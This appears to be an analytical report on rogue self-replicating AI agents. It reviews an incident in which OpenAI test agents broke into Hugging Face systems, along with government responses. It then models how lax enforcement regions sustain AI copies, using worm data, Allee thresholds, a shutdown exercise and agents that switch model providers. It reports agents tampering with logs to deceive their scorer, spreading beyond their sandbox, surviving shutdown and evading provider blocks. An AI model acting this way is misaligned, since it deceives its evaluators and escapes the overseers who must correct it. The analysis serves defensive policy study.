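Both reports left some gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. Two months after the attack, outsiders could still add substantially to the public record. On 25 September, researchers at Parse published another reconstruction of the agents' activity, according to the AI Incident Database. It found, among other things, that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links during the attack. OpenAI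 said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete logs, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

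### What governments did

The companies say they decided on their own to stop the agents. Governments got involved later, mainly to find out what had happened. No federal law required OpenAI to report the attack, and Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien add in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that it probably also fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law.

State attorneys general can subpoena documents even when a company had no duty to report. But this takes time, and a company can resist. California's lawsuit, which alleged stonewalling, came almost four months after the attack became public. An investigation that slow can assign blame and may change how companies behave, but it would be of little use for locating copies that were still spreading.

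A criminal investigation was possible from the start, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. On the day OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. It is also unclear what the authorities did with the complaint. The lawsuits described earlier are civil. Prosecutors often keep criminal investigations secret, so the lack of public charges is only weak evidence that nobody is investigating.

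The US government had shown in June that it could get a leading model taken offline. Export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and Anthropic restored it with a filter that blocked one technique for finding security flaws. This happened before Anthropic disclosed any of its intrusions. The episode is some evidence that Washington will act forcefully against a model that worries it. But the government was dealing with a known company that ran the model on servers it controlled.

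### Agents that somebody owned

Each of these agents had an identifiable organisation behind it that could read its logs and switch it off. OpenAI's agents accessed other companies' networks but did their reasoning on OpenAI's systems, so stopping the tests there stopped the attack everywhere. A self-sustaining population would have no single place where it could be shut down. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a better guide than OpenAI's to what most defenders would face. It could close the security holes, cancel the stolen passwords and rebuild its machines, but the agents kept working elsewhere.

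The agents were also trying to pass tests, and survival mattered to them only as far as it helped with that. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in the four intrusions it examined. OpenAI's agents tampered with some of their logs, but they did so to deceive the program that scored them. They generated so much activity that they crashed a service and drew attention. An AI population that needed to stay hidden to keep running would have a reason to avoid attention, and could take longer to find than these agents did.

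Stopping the agents also required smaller sacrifices than suppressing a rogue population might. OpenAI and Anthropic lost tests, training time and some of their lead over competitors. Nobody had to disconnect a hospital's server, cut off thousands of households or ask a rival government for help. The incidents are good evidence that companies will stop their own agents once they recognise the danger, but they reveal little about how much anyone would sacrifice to stop agents that nobody owns.

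## What uneven enforcement would do to the population

Some countries would sacrifice a lot to remove AI copies that nobody owns. Others would do little, because they lacked the means, distrusted requests to act or hoped to gain something. Copies could spread between the two groups within hours. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the least active countries could undermine the others' efforts.

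### A strict region and a lax one

Suppose that *S* copies run in strict countries and *L* copies run in lax ones. Copies multiply at the same rate *g* everywhere. Strict countries remove them at rate *s* and lax countries at rate *u*, and copies move from lax countries to strict ones at rate *m*. Then

d*L*/d*t* = (*g* − *u* − *m*)*L*

d*S*/d*t* = (*g* − *s*)*S* + *mL*

The lax countries gain new copies and lose those that defenders remove or that move away. The strict countries also gain and lose copies at home, and they receive arrivals from the lax countries (the term *mL*).

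The monthly rates in this example are *g* = 0.3, *s* = 1.0, *u* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.05. All four are assumptions, not estimates. They apply continuously, so defenders take about a month on average to remove a copy in a strict country and ten months in a lax one. Without removal, the population would double every 2.3 months. That is much slower than the ten-day doubling in earlier examples, at which copies would multiply faster than even the strict countries here removed them.

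With these rates, the lax population doubles about every 4.6 months. The strict countries remove copies more than three times as fast as copies multiply, so on their own they could bring 10,000 copies down to one in about 13 months. But copies keep arriving, and the ratio between the two populations settles at

*S*/*L* = *m*/(0.15 + *s* − *g*) = 0.05/0.85 ≈ 6%

where 0.15 is the monthly growth rate of the lax population. The strict countries are left with about 6% as many copies as the lax ones, and that remainder also doubles every 4.6 months.

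Removing copies faster at home helps the strict countries only for a while. If they doubled their removal rate, their share would fall to just under 3%, but about five months later they would have as many copies as before. If they removed 90% of their copies in a single day, the effect would wear off in about seven weeks. The same takedown in the lax countries would set the population there back by about 15 months. One safe haven can therefore undo many takedowns elsewhere, and a single successful operation there may achieve more than years of extra enforcement in the strict countries.

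Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves a similar result for AI agents that an organisation allows to copy themselves. If a few copies start reproducing outside the authorised system, and monitoring removes them fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, every unauthorised line eventually dies out. But the expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding and producing more of them. Cadotte calls this a source–sink process, a term from ecology. In the two-region model, the lax countries are the source and the strict ones are the sink.

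### Shrinking the population and ending it

The table varies only the removal rate in the lax countries and leaves the other assumed rates as they were.

| Removal rate *u* | Lax population | Time for 10,000 copies to fall to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Doubles every 4.6 months | Never |
| 0.25 | Stays level | Never |
| 0.3 | Halves every 14 months | About 15 years |
| 0.5 | Halves every 2.8 months | About 3 years |
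| 1.0 | Halves every 4 weeks | About 1 year |

Eradicating the copies would take much more effort than suppressing them. Lax countries would have to remove copies two and a half times as fast to stop the growth, and ten times as fast to be nearly rid of them in a year. At a removal rate of 0.3, officials could report falling numbers every year and still have thousands of copies left after one year and hundreds after five. The work would need funding for 15 years.

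The 15-year figure depends on the model's assumption that a copy that spreads to a strict country leaves the lax one. Copying software usually leaves the original running. If that happened here, the population in the lax country would lose nothing by spreading, and a removal rate of 0.3 would only hold it level. The one-year figure would hardly change, because removal accounts for nearly all of that decline.

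The equations also give averages, which mean little once only a few copies are left. The last five might all disappear in a week, or one might survive on a forgotten server and rebuild the population.

### Growth and removal rates in real outbreaks

Worms can spread far faster than the model assumes. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, saw the Conficker worm start spreading early on 21 November 2008. By that evening, CAIDA counted 114,911 computers an hour scanning for others to infect. The number then levelled off, apart from a daily cycle, until a new version of the worm appeared at the end of December.

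AI copies spread more slowly, since they have to move gigabytes and work out each attack. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm went from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling roughly every day and a half. Palisade Research extrapolated its own results in a simulator and got 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Palisade calls this an upper limit, since the simulator has an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the laboratory.

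Removal is much slower when nobody is in a hurry. Asghari and colleagues measured Conficker's decline from its peak, which countries typically reached around the end of 2010. In the median country, infections then fell by 37% a year, or about 4% a month, compared with roughly 2% a month when the decline is averaged over six years. Infections fell by about 23% a year in the slower countries and by more than 50% in the faster ones. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Even in the faster countries, the decline was far slower than in the assumed strict region, where numbers would halve every month without arrivals.

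Countries differed more in how many machines Conficker infected than in how fast they cleaned them. At the peak, the share of broadband customers with an infection ranged from 0.01% to over 1%. After accounting for which versions of Windows people used, Asghari and colleagues found that a country's level of technical development and its rate of software piracy explained most of this variation. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off updates for fear of losing the software. A country can therefore end up with many infected machines even if its government never decided to tolerate them.

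A high removal rate will not shrink the population if machines are infected again just as quickly. This happened with Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 someone, possibly its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program to kill it. About two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 found by other researchers in 2022. The number was roughly stable even though the median infection lasted about ten hours and the mean about 49 hours.

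A mean of 49 hours corresponds to a removal rate of about 15 a month, 15 times what the model assumes for strict countries. Since the population stayed level, new infections must have appeared just as fast. Many were probably reinfections of devices whose owners had not fixed the flaw. AI copies could return in the same way if they were deleted without securing the machines they ran on.

Mozi's population also shifted between countries without any improvement in the malware. In September 2025, infections rose sharply in Pakistan, going from 4 infected addresses to 1,014 at one internet provider. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old, vulnerable devices had come online. The population in a lax region can therefore grow suddenly even if the program is years out of date and nobody controls it.

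Only 83 devices, or 0.02% of the network, stayed active throughout the months in which the team mapped the connections between devices. But 71% of the other devices had at least one of them in their address lists, so an attacker who removed these few could make it much harder for the rest to find each other. AI copies that relied on a similarly small group of long-lasting contacts would have the same weakness, unless they noticed the losses and chose new contacts.

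### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that defenders can remove the same share of copies every month. In practice they would find the easy ones first, leaving those on neglected machines or better at hiding. If copies behaved differently from one another, partial removal would also favour the ones that were hardest to find, much as stopping antibiotics too early favours resistant bacteria. Conficker is mild evidence against this worry, because its numbers fell by a nearly constant percentage until the data ended in 2014. But nearly a million machines were still infected then, so the data do not show how hard the last thousand would be to clean. Conficker's makers had also long since stopped changing it.

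Growth would not stay constant either. A population can run out of vulnerable machines, money or computing power, and most of these limits would slow a large population more than a small one. The lax region would therefore be less dangerous than endless doubling suggests. Its population might level off, as Mozi did, but it would still send copies abroad. If the lax countries had a steady 100,000 copies, the strict ones would have about 7,000.

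Defenders would learn as well. Removal might be slow for the first few months and then speed up once defenders could recognise the copies' traffic or had agreed on a procedure with cloud hosts. The AI could also improve, since copies might download better open-weight models as companies released them. It is hard to say which side would gain more. Defenders have more computing power, but they have to share their lessons across borders, and the countries with lax enforcement are probably the least likely to use those lessons.

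### Populations too small to grow

The model treats each copy as acting alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens if copies work together to take over new machines, so that a larger population succeeds more often. In their model, the growth rate of a population of *N* copies is proportional to

κ*p*(*N*) − μ

Here *p*(*N*) is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new copies per existing copy after a success, and μ is the share of copies lost during an attempt. The population grows only if *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ. Because *p* rises with *N*, there can be a critical size below which the population declines and above which it grows, even if no single copy becomes more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

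In one example, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, and the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. With a modest gain from collaboration, it reaches that rate at about 463 copies. This threshold is very sensitive to how quickly copies are removed. If defenders raised losses by half, so that the copies needed a 30% success rate, the same formula would put the threshold at about 21,000 copies.

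This possibility offers the best hope of eradication, because defenders would not have to find every copy. They could push the population below the threshold, then keep up the pressure while the rest died out. A haven would make this less likely to work, since a large group there could share its discoveries with small groups elsewhere and keep them growing. The threshold also depends on a single copy being unable to replace its own losses. In the Palisade test, one copy started a chain of three more without help, though against easy targets.

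Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory and do not claim that current populations are near a threshold. They assume that computing power never becomes scarce and that larger populations are no easier to detect. Relaxing either assumption would make it harder for a large population to keep growing.

### A shutdown that missed a few copies

In the scenario exercise in Washington, an international shutdown suppressed the rogue AI without eradicating it, because hidden copies survived. The players had better conditions than real defenders could expect, because the AI was easy to recognise and governments cooperated. But the players had switched off other AI systems that might have helped them fight it.

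In terms of the two-region model, the removal rate was high in every country but zero on a few machines that nobody knew to check. A lax region can therefore be a set of forgotten servers, even in the country with the strictest enforcement.

The exercise is still weak evidence. The public account is one participant's recollection of a single game, about a year later. The players never saw the hidden copies win, and they might have been more optimistic if those copies had been today's open-weight models. The four runs of RAND's exercise by Smith and colleagues at least show which reactions recurred between groups, but no number of games can measure how well real copies would hide.

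### Copies that can change providers

A company can be a weak enforcer too. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on a computer. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, make each agent distinct. The agent can copy them to a rented server in about a second and keep using a model hosted by some company for its reasoning. Blocking the agent stops it only until it switches to another provider, so a provider that does not check its customers would have the same effect as a country with lax enforcement.

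The post lists other places to intervene, including the server host, the agent's sources of money and security flaws in the agent software. It suggests that providers might be able to eliminate such agents early. Once the agents had spread and begun to vary, the ones best at surviving would leave the most copies, and removal could become much harder or impossible.

In the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, one reader argued that cutting off access to hosted models would not stop agents that could move between providers or fall back on an open-weight model, and that a coordinated shutdown would be very hard once the population was diverse enough. The post's author agreed about a diverse population but doubted that the first wave would do much harm. Open models were then too weak at long tasks, so the agents would depend on a handful of companies that could cut them off. The author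 also doubted that evolution would necessarily help the agents, since many lineages die out.

The doubt about open models has weakened quickly. Another reader had expected them to match March's leading models in six to nine months, between September and December 2026. In the May tests by Air and colleagues, the best open-weight model already succeeded as often as GPT-5.4, a leading closed model released in March. GLM-5.2's results in Anthropic's October study also weaken that doubt.

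Success over several generations is less certain. When Air and colleagues required an agent to launch its own successor against the next target, a larger open-weight model produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need about 16 attempts to replace itself before defenders removed it. Copies in a country or on a service where nobody was looking for them would have time to make that many.
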